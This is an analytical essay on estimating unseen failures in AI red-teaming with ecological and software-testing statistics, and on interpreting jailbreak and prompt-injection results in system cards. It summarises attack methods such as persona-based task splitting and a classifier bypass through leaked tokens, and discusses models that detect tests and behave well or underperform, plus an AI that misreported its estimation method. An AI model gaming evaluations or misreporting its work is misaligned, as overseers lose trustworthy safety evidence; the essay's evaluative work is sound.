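With Corbet's counts and another two years of trapping, the formula predicts about 75 new species (own calculation). In the red-teaming example, another 1,000 attempts should reveal between two and three new kinds. For another 2,000 attempts, t is 1 and the forecast becomes erratic, because each of the five common kinds adds one if it appeared an odd number of times and subtracts one if it appeared an even number. Depending on how the 48 successes are divided, the forecast is six, two or minus two (own calculations).

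Corbet had enough species for most of these odd and even counts to cancel out, but a red team with 14 kinds does not. Smoothed versions of the formula give less weight to kinds seen many times. Eriksson explains that they become essential once the new test is larger than the old one, because the later terms then grow so fast that the original formula is useless. To predict much further ahead, statisticians have to assume a shape for the distribution of rare kinds. Under the power law that Eriksson uses, another 18,000 attempts would reveal about 24 new kinds (own calculation). This is consistent with Chao's "at least six", but the estimate depends almost entirely on the power law.

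Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, study how fragile these estimates are in small samples. In one example, they asked a language model the same question 15 times and got answers with six different meanings, three of which appeared only once (singletons). The Good-Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20%. With one more singleton it would have been 27%, and with one fewer, 13% (own calculation). Their correction pulls an estimate towards 50%, and pulls harder when singletons make up more of the evidence.

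In this example the correction raised the estimate by 0.4 percentage points to 20.4%, closer to the 21% they took as the true value. But the estimate's standard error is about 18 percentage points (own calculation), so the change makes no practical difference. In their 360 experiments on artificial distributions and word counts, the correction helped most in small samples with many rare kinds. The 21% example also shows how low Chao's bound can be. It assumes 21 unseen meanings, each with a probability of 1%, but Chao's formula gives 2.25.

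### What software testers learned

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer tests another program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. After a week without a crash, a security researcher has to decide whether to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the ecologists' methods to this decision by treating each input as a captured animal and the path it takes through the code as the animal's species.

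He ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library for a week. It found no crashes, but it kept finding new paths:

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Estimated total, by Chao's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

The first two totals are our own calculations from Böhme's counts. The estimate after 12 hours should have been a lower bound, but it was almost 1,000 higher than the number of paths AFL found in a week. After 24 hours, AFL appeared to have found 98% of all paths, but it then found about 300 more, so the true share was below 95%. AFL uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so its draws are not independent, which may explain part of the swing between the two estimates. In a total of 8.2 months of tests on six programs,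 Böhme found that the estimates became less biased and more precise as the number of inputs grew.

The adaptive search also led to an underestimate of how much of the code AFL would reach. After ten minutes, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had discovered something that opened up a large new part of the program. This jump could not have been predicted from the earlier results. A red-teamer who discovers a new trick may have a similar run of successes.

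Because Böhme counted paths instead of crashes, he could estimate the remaining risk without any failures. An input that exposes a new vulnerability must take a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new vulnerability. After 24 hours, the Good-Turing estimate of this limit was about 8 in 10 million. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much lower limit for the same run, about 2 in 100 million (own calculation). The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it measures how quickly the fuzzer is still finding behaviour that nobody has checked.

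Testers could do the same after a test in which no attack worked against a language model, by counting the attack types they tried instead of the types that worked. If five of 1,000 attempts each used a type that no other attempt used, the next attempt has about a 0.5% chance of using an untried type. Even if every untried type always worked, they would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate (own calculation). Here too, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit, 0.3%, if the attempts are independent.

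Böhme notes that all these claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. The equivalent for red-teaming is the range of attacks that a particular team would eventually try, so none of the formulas covers an attack that the team would never think of.

### Uses in machine learning

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to include situations that a developer has seen too rarely. Its measure is the total probability of all situations with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ is 1, this is the missing mass. In the red-teaming example, a developer who needs at least two examples of a weakness to fix it would set τ to 2. The chance that the next attempt causes a failure of a kind seen once or never is then about (f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.6% (own calculation).

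Pal and colleagues applied the measure to motion-sensor data and to 275 hospital admissions. With τ at 5, both had a blind-spot mass of about 95%. However, they calculated these results from observed frequencies, not with the Good-Turing formula. Anything that has never occurred has an observed frequency of zero, so their method always gives a missing mass of exactly zero. The 95% therefore shows how thinly the data cover the situations already seen, and it depends on how finely those situations are divided. When they divided the activities in one set of sensor data by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the number of situations rose from 14 to 78 and the blind-spot mass rose with it.

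The closest existing method to what red-teamers need is in Li, Hays and colleagues' *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). Testers who check f₁/n repeatedly and stop as soon as it is low enough will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating an upper bound that holds at every step simultaneously with 95% confidence, so testers can check as often as they like.

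The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new failure is still at least 10%. In its simplest form, with the largest bets, a gambler's money grows by 10% after every session without a new failure and falls by 90% after every session with one. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so reaching that amount is good evidence against the claim. This takes 32 sessions in a row without a new failure, and recovering from one new failure takes 25 such sessions (own calculations). Early failures would wipe out most of this gambler's money, so the full method averages over many starting times and bet sizes.

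Li and colleagues tested it on records of real sessions with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. Sampling from these records, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. That is a weak guarantee for so many sessions, since at most 21% of sessions contained any failure (own calculation). With an automated judge, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

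They also allow a failure to count as new if none of the fixes made so far would have prevented it, a definition that suits developers well. The guarantee requires sessions drawn independently from the traffic expected in deployment. Testers may oversample some tasks if they know by how much.

### Why red-teaming breaks the assumptions

In Test B, testers choose attack types from a list of 20 and use each one 50 times. Because no type appears exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt uses an untried type is zero. That estimate is correct for a team that will never depart from its list, but it doesn't show that only 20 types exist.

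Attackers who choose their own methods don't try every type of attack equally often either. In a red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fiction, one of seven families of attack. Data poisoning, another family, had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Some successes may therefore be rare because few people try the attack that produces them, even if it often works. The Good-Turing estimate reflects both how often people try an attack and how often it works, so it applies only to the next attempt by a similar group of people.

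Even the same group may change its habits. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked the popularity of jailbreaks during 2023, using votes on a website where people share them, and found that some prompts could suddenly go viral. An attack that appeared once in 2,000 attempts before release might be one of the most common a month later. An attacker that learns during a test can also bias the estimate in either direction. If it keeps returning to what has worked, as ASPIRE did when it ran only its Exploit component, it will produce few singletons and the estimated missing mass will be small. An attacker that searches for new ideas may instead produce many more singletons than an ordinary attacker would.

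Successes also come in clusters, because a person who finds a trick tends to repeat it. Eriksson discusses this problem with butterflies, which gather with others of their species, and recommends treating each day's catch as one independent draw. For red-teaming, the draw could be one person's whole session. Suppose 50 people made the 2,000 attempts, 40 each, and each of the three kinds seen twice came from one person repeating an attack. Then nine kinds, these three and the six singletons, were each found by only one person, so the next person should find 9/50, or 0.18, new kinds on average. Treating the attempts as independent would give 40 × 0.3%, or 0.12 (own calculations).

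The estimates depend even more on how testers divide successes into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that failing to merge paraphrases creates extra singletons and inflates the Good-Turing estimate. If three of the six singletons in the example were rewordings of common attacks, the estimate would fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, and Chao's bound from 6 unseen kinds to 1.5. If instead each of the three kinds seen twice was two different kinds, there would be 12 singletons and no kind seen twice, and the Good-Turing estimate would double to 0.6%. Chao's formula would then divide by zero, but a standard variant for such cases, f₁(f₁ − 1)/[2(f₂ + 1)], gives 66 unseen kinds (own calculations).

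False alarms have a similar effect, because a harmless response that a judge misreads may not resemble any real failure. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about two such errors among the 1,940 unsuccessful attempts. If two of the six singletons were false alarms, removing them would lower Chao's bound from 6 to 2.7 (own calculations). Testers should therefore check every singleton by hand, which takes little time because there are so few.

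### Comparing two teams

Capture-recapture is another way to estimate how many kinds of failure remain unfound. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two red teams could work separately and compare their results. If one finds 12 kinds of failure, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so an estimated four remain unfound (own calculations).

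The method assumes that when one team finds an attack type, the other team doesn't become more likely to find it. Red teams that read the same papers and forums will violate this assumption, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. If two teams use completely different methods, their lists can overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing, Chao's formula or capture-recapture to jailbreaks. Researchers have used capture-recapture for related counting problems. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), for example, includes a task where an AI system must estimate the number of unique documents across several overlapping collections. In one run, the system claimed to use capture-recapture but instead scaled up a small sample. Anyone who applies these methods to red-teaming should publish how many kinds they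 saw once, twice and so on, so that others can check the calculation.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve requires fewer assumptions. It shows how many distinct failures testers have found after each attempt, and the Good-Turing estimate is roughly its slope at the end of the test. If the curve is still rising steeply, the test is clearly incomplete.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of harmful tasks on which an attacker has succeeded at least once. Its attacking system, STING, invents an innocent-looking persona, divides a harmful task into steps, and talks an AI agent through them. STING tries up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten messages each, and stops at the first success. If all ten fail, the paper counts the task as not yet broken rather than safe, because an eleventh strategy might have worked.

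To summarise a curve in one number, they add up its height after each strategy. Suppose two agents both fail on half the tasks within ten strategies, but one fails on that half at the first strategy and the other only at the tenth. Their totals are 5 and 0.5 (own calculation), while the ordinary attack success rate is 50% for both.

The scores for completing harmful tasks had not clearly levelled off by ten strategies. Doubling the number of strategies from five to ten raised the average score from 28.0 to 32.3 out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 67.8 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, an open model. The other three agents' scores rose by three to five points.

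Even if the curve had been level, the agents could still have been vulnerable to other attacks. Talokar and colleagues also tried X-Teaming, an automated attacker designed for chatbots. With five strategies per task, it scored 2.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 28.0 for STING.

### A bounty for a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the longest documented search of this kind. Anthropic guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers trained to block dangerous questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all questions in such a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90%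 interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports in Sharma and colleagues' study contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met the standard on more than five. In the most successful reports, attackers mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they seemed harmless or by getting the model to produce very long answers likely to mention the right topics.

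The number of people attacking a model may matter more than the thousands of hours they spend, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Since none of the 183 people succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another similar person would succeed is 1.6%. If the true chance were 0.2%, a group of 183 would have a 31% chance of at least one success, and a group of 1,000 would have an 86% chance (own calculations). A public release exposes a model to far more people than that. They may also have stronger motives, since the bounty paid out for half the detail and gave participants little reason to look for anything better.

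One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that the classifiers had worked, but the software around them had kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after a classifier flagged it. A test based on a list of jailbreak techniques could easily have missed this, because the weakness was in that software rather than in the model or the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested later classifiers on 5,681 automated attacks built from techniques and text changes that they had left out of the training data. The model refused more than 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. Withholding some known types directly tests how well a defence copes with types its developers didn't train it on. But the test can't include types that nobody has invented, and those may differ more from the training data than the withheld ones did.

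## When does varied evidence deserve more confidence than repeated evidence?

Varied evidence deserves more confidence when it rules out explanations that repeated evidence leaves open. If a series of attacks turns up no failures, the model may be safe, the team may have tried the wrong attacks, or the judge may have missed the failures. Adding attack types makes it less likely that the team tried only the wrong ones, but it doesn't help if the judge is faulty.

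Philosophers of science call the general claim the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier state that the more diverse a set of evidence is, the more strongly it confirms a hypothesis, other things being equal. One of the things held equal is the strength of each piece of evidence on its own.

Paul Horwich, in 1982, and John Earman, in 1992, gave the main Bayesian defence, which is that varied evidence rules out more of the hypothesis's rivals. For the two tests, let "safe" mean that none of the 20 attack types ever works. A safe model always produces a clean run, so Bayes' theorem reduces to

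P(safe | clean run) = P(safe) / P(clean run)

where P(clean run) is an average over all the hypotheses, including the unsafe ones. The less likely a clean run was beforehand, the more it raises confidence.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to be vulnerable to one of the 20 attack types, which works on 10% of attempts. Each type is equally likely to be the one that works. A team has made 50 attempts with fiction, and all of them failed. The chance that another 50 will all fail is 99.99% with fiction and 97.4% with a new type (own calculations). Another 50 failures with fiction would therefore add almost no evidence that the model is safe, while 50 failures with a new type would add slightly more.

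### Four ways for the model to be unsafe

Whether Test B beats Test A depends on which rival one has in mind. The table compares four rivals with the hypothesis that the model is safe, starting each time from even odds (own calculations):

| Rival hypothesis | Chance of a clean Test A | Chance of a clean Test B | Probability of the rival after A | Probability of the rival after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
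| One unknown type of the 20 works on 10% of attempts | 0.95 | 0.005 | 49% | 0.5% |
| Every type works on 0.1% of attempts | 0.37 | 0.37 | 27% | 27% |
| Only Test A's type works, on 0.2% of attempts | 0.14 | 0.90 | 12% | 47% |
| The model behaves well whenever it detects a test | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A safe model always passes and the prior odds are even, so after a clean run, the posterior odds of the rival hypothesis against safety equal the chance of that run under the rival hypothesis. If the rival is that the model has a single unknown weak type, the odds are 0.95 to 1 after a clean run of Test A and about 1 to 194 after a clean run of Test B.

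Test B is far better at detecting a serious weakness to an unknown type of attack. If the model is equally weak to every type, the tests are equally good. Test A is better if the weakness is slight and involves the type Test A used, because 50 attempts will usually miss something that works once in 500. Neither test can distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only during tests.

A tester has to consider all the rivals together. If the model has a 50% chance of being safe and each rival has a 12.5% chance of being true, a clean Test A raises the probability of safety to 62% and a clean Test B raises it to 64%. Test B's advantage almost disappears because these priors treat a slight weakness in Test A's type as being as likely as a serious weakness in any of the 20. If the slight weakness were equally likely to be in any type, Test A would raise the probability of safety to only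 55%, and Test B would still raise it to 64% (own calculations).

Repetition therefore needs a reason to suspect the type that the team repeats. Suppose the model has exactly one weak type. The table shows how likely it must be that this is Test A's type before a clean Test A is stronger evidence than a clean Test B (own calculations):

| Success rate of the weak type | Test A is stronger if the chance that it picked the weak type is above |
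|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 99.5% |

A team that picks one of 20 attack types at random has a 5% chance of picking the weak one, and at those odds Test A never wins. An experienced red-teamer who can identify the weak type one time in five should repeat the type they pick if they are worried about a weakness at the 0.2% level, and spread their attempts across types if they are worried about one at 1% or more.

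### When agreement from one source counts for more

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2002 and 2003 that the variety-of-evidence thesis is not always true. In their model, an unreliable source gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is. Repeated agreement from one source is evidence that the source is reliable, and this can outweigh the benefit of consulting a second source.

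A simplified version of the model shows the effect. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case its reports are always correct. Otherwise, it gives a positive report 20% of the time, at random. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, two positive reports from one source raise its probability to 79%, while one positive report from each of two such sources raises it only to 71%. An unreliable source gives two positive reports only 4% of the time, so the pair raises the chance that the source is reliable from 10% to 58%. With two sources, each source's chance of being reliable rises only to 25% (own calculations).

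If r is the probability that a source is reliable and α is the probability that an unreliable source gives a positive report, agreement from one source counts for more only if

2α + r/(1 − r) < 1

which requires α to be below one half (own calculation). For a red-team test of safety, the positive report is a clean run. An unreliable test is one with useless attacks or a judge that overlooks failures, and such a test comes back clean almost every time. α is then close to 1, so this exception can't apply to Tests A and B.

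Claveau (2013) objected to the random device and treated an unreliable source as biased, always erring in the same direction. This describes a bad test better. Suppose a testing method has a 30% chance of being unable to find any failure, and otherwise always exposes an unsafe model. One clean run raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 77%. Running the same method again leaves it at 77%, while a clean run with an equally reliable, independent method raises it to 92% (own calculations).

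Claveau found that with biased sources, complete independence always gave stronger confirmation than complete dependence. When he allowed for degrees of independence, more independence sometimes gave weaker confirmation, but only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes also varied the assumptions about reliability and concluded that what one can infer from consistent results depends on how one models an unreliable source.

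Claveau and Grenier found exceptions even with fairly reliable sources. They distinguish two kinds of variety. Evidence can come from sources that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason, such as different research teams, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. Test B is more varied than Test A only in the second sense, because it covers more attack types but may use the same judge and team throughout.

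One of their numerical examples fits a case in which red-teamers have found failures and want to know whether the model is unsafe in general. Each attack type has a 33% chance of working on an unsafe model and a 1% chance on a safe one. The judge has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable judge has a 33% chance of flagging everything as a failure, and otherwise flags nothing. If the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the judge's verdict that one attack type works raises the probability that the model is unsafe to 79%. Testing that type again with the same judge has to give the same answer, so the probability stays at 79%.

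If the tester tries a different type of attack and the judge flags that too, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 67%. Two given types would both work on only about one unsafe model in nine, so a judge that flags everything is now the more likely explanation. The probability of such a judge rises from 8% before the tests to 39% after one flagged type and 67% after two.

This reversal can happen only if the consequence is less likely to hold when the hypothesis is true than to be absent when the hypothesis is false. In the example, an attack type works on 33% of unsafe models and fails on 99% of safe ones. Claveau and Grenier find a reversal in 28% of the possible combinations of values when both reports come from one source, and in 18% when the sources' reliability is independent. These percentages weight every combination equally, so they don't show how often reversals occur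 in practice. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

A clean test doesn't meet the condition for a reversal. The hypothesis is now that the AI model is safe, and the consequence is that a given attack type fails. This is very likely if the AI model is safe, because a safe model resists practically every type, and not especially rare if it is unsafe, because an unsafe model also resists many of them. In this probability model, adding a new attack type to a clean test therefore always helps more than repeating an old one.

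The condition can hold for reported failures, but a simple remedy is to read a few harmless responses that the judge has assessed and see whether it flags them all. Once the judge is known to be reliable, finding one attack type that works makes it 97% likely that the model is unsafe, and finding two makes it 99.9% likely (own calculations).

### Using two methods to find software faults

Software engineers have measured the benefit of variety more directly. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, ask how many faults survive when programmers use two methods to look for them. Let θ_A(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i, and θ_B(i) the same for method B. If one search for a given fault doesn't affect the outcome of another, the probability that both methods miss a randomly chosen fault is

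E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where E is the average over faults. Using method A twice gives

E[θ_A²] = E[θ_A]² + Var(θ_A)

Repeating a method can at best match two independent searches, because a variance is never negative, and it does worse if some faults are harder to find with that method than others. Using two different methods can work better than two independent searches, because their covariance can be negative. This happens when the faults that are hard to find with one method are easy to find with the other.

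We can treat attack types as the methods and a weakness in the model as the fault. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then the probability that the attacks miss the weakness. Ball and colleagues' persona attack and prefix injection might have negative covariance, since they did well on different models.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment with computer science students. The researchers gave the students two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight deliberate faults. After some exclusions, 27 students had read the code and 36 had tested the running program. Testers and code readers tended to miss different faults. In the second program, 94% of testers and only 15% of code readers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of code readers missed another.

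No student used both methods, so Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that each combination would miss:

| | Two code readings | Two rounds of testing | One of each | One of each, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second program | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

For both programs, combining the methods works better than using either one twice, even though code reading was the better method on its own. For the first program the covariance is slightly positive, so the combination does slightly worse than independent searches would.

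Suppose a program like the second has a 50% chance of being free of faults and a 50% chance of containing one of the eight, each equally likely. The probability of a fault falls to 20% after two code readings that find nothing, and to 15% after one reading and one round of testing that find nothing (own calculations). The gain is useful but much smaller than Test B's gain over Test A, because either method can find most of the faults. An attack type, however, may have no chance of exposing a weakness to another type.

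Littlewood and colleagues also prove that one use of each method is always better when using A twice and using B twice would be equally effective. The proof needs only the fact that a square can't be negative. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² is above zero unless the methods are identical, and multiplying it out gives

2E[θ_A θ_B] < E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]

If the two terms on the right are equal, E[θ_A θ_B] must be smaller than either. The result extends to more than two methods. If they are interchangeable in effectiveness, the best plan is to use them all as evenly as possible, as Test B does with its 20 types.

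Using two different methods can miss more faults than repeating one if the methods aren't equally effective. If one method has a 10% chance of missing each fault and the other has a 60% chance, using the better method twice misses 1% of faults on average, while using each once misses 6% (own calculation). So a red team shouldn't give half its attempts to an obsolete jailbreak just for variety.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that using the average miss rate for each class of fault makes repetition look better than it is, because the average leaves out how much faults within a class differ. This affects one of their own calculations, which predicts results for a new program in which half the faults involve a particular kind of route label. With class averages, two rounds of testing would miss 19.2% of faults and one round of each method would miss 19.4%, so repetition appears slightly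 better even though the covariance is negative. With the miss rates of the individual faults, two rounds of testing would miss 23.4% and one round of each method would miss 19.5% (own calculation), so variety is better.

Testers can easily make the same error with attacks. If they average the success rates of several kinds of fiction attack, they will overestimate what they can find by repeating just one of them.

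### Safety arguments with two legs

Regulators of safety-critical software sometimes ask for two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. For example, the developer may test the software many times and also prove mathematically that it meets its specification. If one argument contains a mistake, the other may still hold. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines how much using different arguments can increase confidence in claims about safety and reliability.

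Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, build a Bayesian model of an argument that combines testing with verification. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. The testing leg is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the verification leg is a proof that the system meets its specification. Either leg could mislead, because the specification could be wrong, and so could the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the system responded correctly to each test. A judge does the same job in red-teaming.

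In one example, testing alone and proof alone each leave a 12% probability that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would give 1.4% (own calculation). They are not independent, because people who misunderstand what the system should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. When Littlewood and Wright made errors in the specification and the oracle very highly correlated, adding the proof slightly lowered the confidence that testing alone had given.

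Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favorable evidence lowered confidence a lot. In one, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced the probability that the claim was true from 99.6% to 66.8%. A faulty oracle explained such a long clean run more easily, so the probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47% (own calculation), and in this example a faulty oracle tended to go with an unsafe system. In another case, testing alone raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but a successful proof then lowered it to 96.7%. They found these cases by searching for extreme values, and they doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs involved.

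A similar reversal can happen in red-teaming with less extreme numbers. Suppose a good model fails on 0.1% of attempts and a bad one on 2%, and a new model has a 90% chance of being good. There is also a 1% chance that the judge misses every failure. In that case, the model is as likely to be bad as good, perhaps because the developer used the same judge in training and so didn't fix the failures it misses. After 1,000 attempts with no reported failure, the probability that the model is good rises to 98.5%. After 5,000, it falls to 69%, because even a good model would probably have failed by then, so a faulty judge is the more likely explanation (own calculations).

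Testers can avoid this problem by giving the judge some responses they already know are failures. If the judge flags them, 5,000 clean attempts are again stronger evidence than 1,000. A few hundred of these checks may therefore add more confidence than thousands of further attacks, varied or repeated.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

All the calculations so far start from a full set of prior probabilities, which few people could honestly supply. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a claim about a system's probability of failure but is unsure whether it is true. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from this kind of partial belief and uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the most pessimistic result.

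This method gives a very different view of Tests A and B. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that none of the 20 attack types ever works, and has no opinion about how the model would behave if that is wrong. The tester wants to know the chance that the next attempt, using a randomly chosen type, succeeds. Before any testing, this chance is 10% in the worst case, where an unsafe model fails every time.

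After a clean Test A, the worst case is an unsafe model that resists Test A's type of attack but fails every time on the other 19. Such a model would always pass Test A, so the clean result doesn't reduce the 10% doubt, and the next attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding. After a clean Test B, it is no longer plausible that the model is unsafe and fails often. The worst case is then a model on which every type works in about 0.1% of attempts. Higher rates would probably have produced a failure during the test, and lower rates would make the next attempt less likely to succeed. The next attempt therefore has at most a 0.004% chance of succeeding (own calculations).

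Test A does so badly because the method allows the other types to be as dangerous as possible. A tester who thinks that resistance to one type is evidence of resistance to the others will find 9.5% much too high, but has to defend that assumption, since Test A provides no evidence for it. Test B doesn't need the assumption for these 20 types, though it would need a similar one for attack types outside the list.

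### Causes that all the attacks share

Twenty attack types can provide much less varied evidence than twenty independent tests if one cause could make them all fail. The most obvious such cause is a faulty judge. If there is a 10% chance that the judge can't recognise the relevant failures, an unsafe model has at least a 10% chance of a clean run, however many attack types the team tries. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean run can't raise the probability that it is safe above 91%. With two judges that each have an independent 10% chance of this fault, the limit is 99% (own calculations).

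A judge that misses failures at random does less harm, because a clean run then requires many separate mistakes. If the judge missed 21 of 48 failures, as one classifier did in Wan and colleagues' study, a model with one attack type that works on 10% of attempts would have a 5.5% chance of a clean Test B, compared with 0.5% under a perfect judge (own calculation). More attempts would make up for random misses, but would not help if the classifier missed every failure from that attack type.

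Adding a second judge is like adding a second method of finding faults, so the benefit depends on the covariance of their mistakes. Another classifier in the same study missed 35 of the 48 attacks. If a tester counted a failure whenever either classifier flagged one, the pair could miss between 8 and 21 of the attacks, or about 15 if their mistakes were independent (own calculations). The second judge adds nothing in the worst case, where it also misses all 21 attacks that the better classifier missed.

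The model that writes the attacks can also be a shared cause. If it refuses to write them for some goals, as AutoPI's did, a tester who asks it for 20 techniques will get 20 labels but few real attempts at those goals. A human team can similarly miss attacks if nobody on it speaks a certain language or knows how a certain tool works. Giving the second half of the work to different people helps, even if they use some of the same attack types.

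The target model may be the most serious shared cause. If it detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, all the clean results have the same explanation, which is unrelated to safety. Kaur describes this as a chain in which the model's true state determines the policy it adopts under test, and that policy determines every result. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, no later step in a chain can carry more information about the start than an earlier step passed on. If the policy is to refuse everything during a test, safe and unsafe models give identical results, and combining many kinds of test can't separate them. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, so this is not only a theoretical possibility.

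How much variety helps against a model that recognises tests depends on what gives the test away. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of attempts of every type when it doesn't suspect a test, and never fails when it does. The table gives the chance of a clean run in three cases (own calculations):

| What the model recognises | Clean Test A | Clean Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine attempts in ten, at random | 0.37 | 0.37 |
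| Eighteen of the 20 attack types | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| The testing software, with a 90% chance that it gives the test away | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the model never recognised a test, the chance of a clean run would be 0.004% for either test. If it recognises each attempt as a test independently of the others, the effect is like a lower failure rate, and ten times as many attempts make up for it. If certain attack types look like tests, Test B still includes two types that don't, while Test A probably uses one that does. If the model recognises something in the software, such as an invented company name or an inbox with only three emails, every attempt in both tests is equally useless.

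If a model might behave better when it recognises a test, a team needs to vary the setting as well as the attack. It could run some of the attacks both in the usual test environment and in a copy of a real deployment, with real documents and tools, then compare the failure rates. A higher rate in the realistic setting would suggest that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, though the two settings may also differ in other ways. If the rates are equal, the setting may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both settings as tests.

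## What do published safety reports let a reader conclude?

Most people who rely on a red-team test see only a sentence or a percentage in a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. They don't see the result of each attempt, so they have to work out what the testers counted.

Some of these statements contain no number. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This is a zero-failure result, but nobody can calculate a bound on the failure rate from it without knowing how many people tried, how long they spent and what would have made a jailbreak critical. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model card for that model describes its red-teaming results only as having "satisfied required launch thresholds".

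Google also published a 217-page safety report on Argon. thezvi found many of its scores impossible to interpret and complained that it compares Argon with different earlier Gemini models at different points, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Choosing the comparison after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement, for the same reason that the best of 20 observed success rates tends to be too high.

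### Results by setting

Other reports are more detailed. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 splits prompt injection results by the software the agent works in, the number of attempts and whether Anthropic's extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

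If the coding test consisted of 200 independent attempts in total, the upper bound on its success rate is 1.5%. Single attempts on the graphical interface succeeded at about 12 times that rate (own calculations). VentureBeat describes the attack as the same in both settings, so the setting caused the difference. A reader who saw only the coding result would have had no warning of the higher success rate on the graphical interface.

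Comparing one card with the next is harder. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. Those attacks came from Shade, an adaptive tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Unless Shade also attacked Opus 4.6 on the same coding tasks, the zero for Opus 4.6 estimates something different, and the higher figures for Opus 4.8 don't show that security declined.

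### One published zero, step by step

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a result from the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Attacks on the model working as a browser agent succeeded in 0% of 129 test scenarios. According to VentureBeat, professional red-teamers attacked Opus 4.8 in the same number of web environments, which Anthropic had kept out of that model's training.

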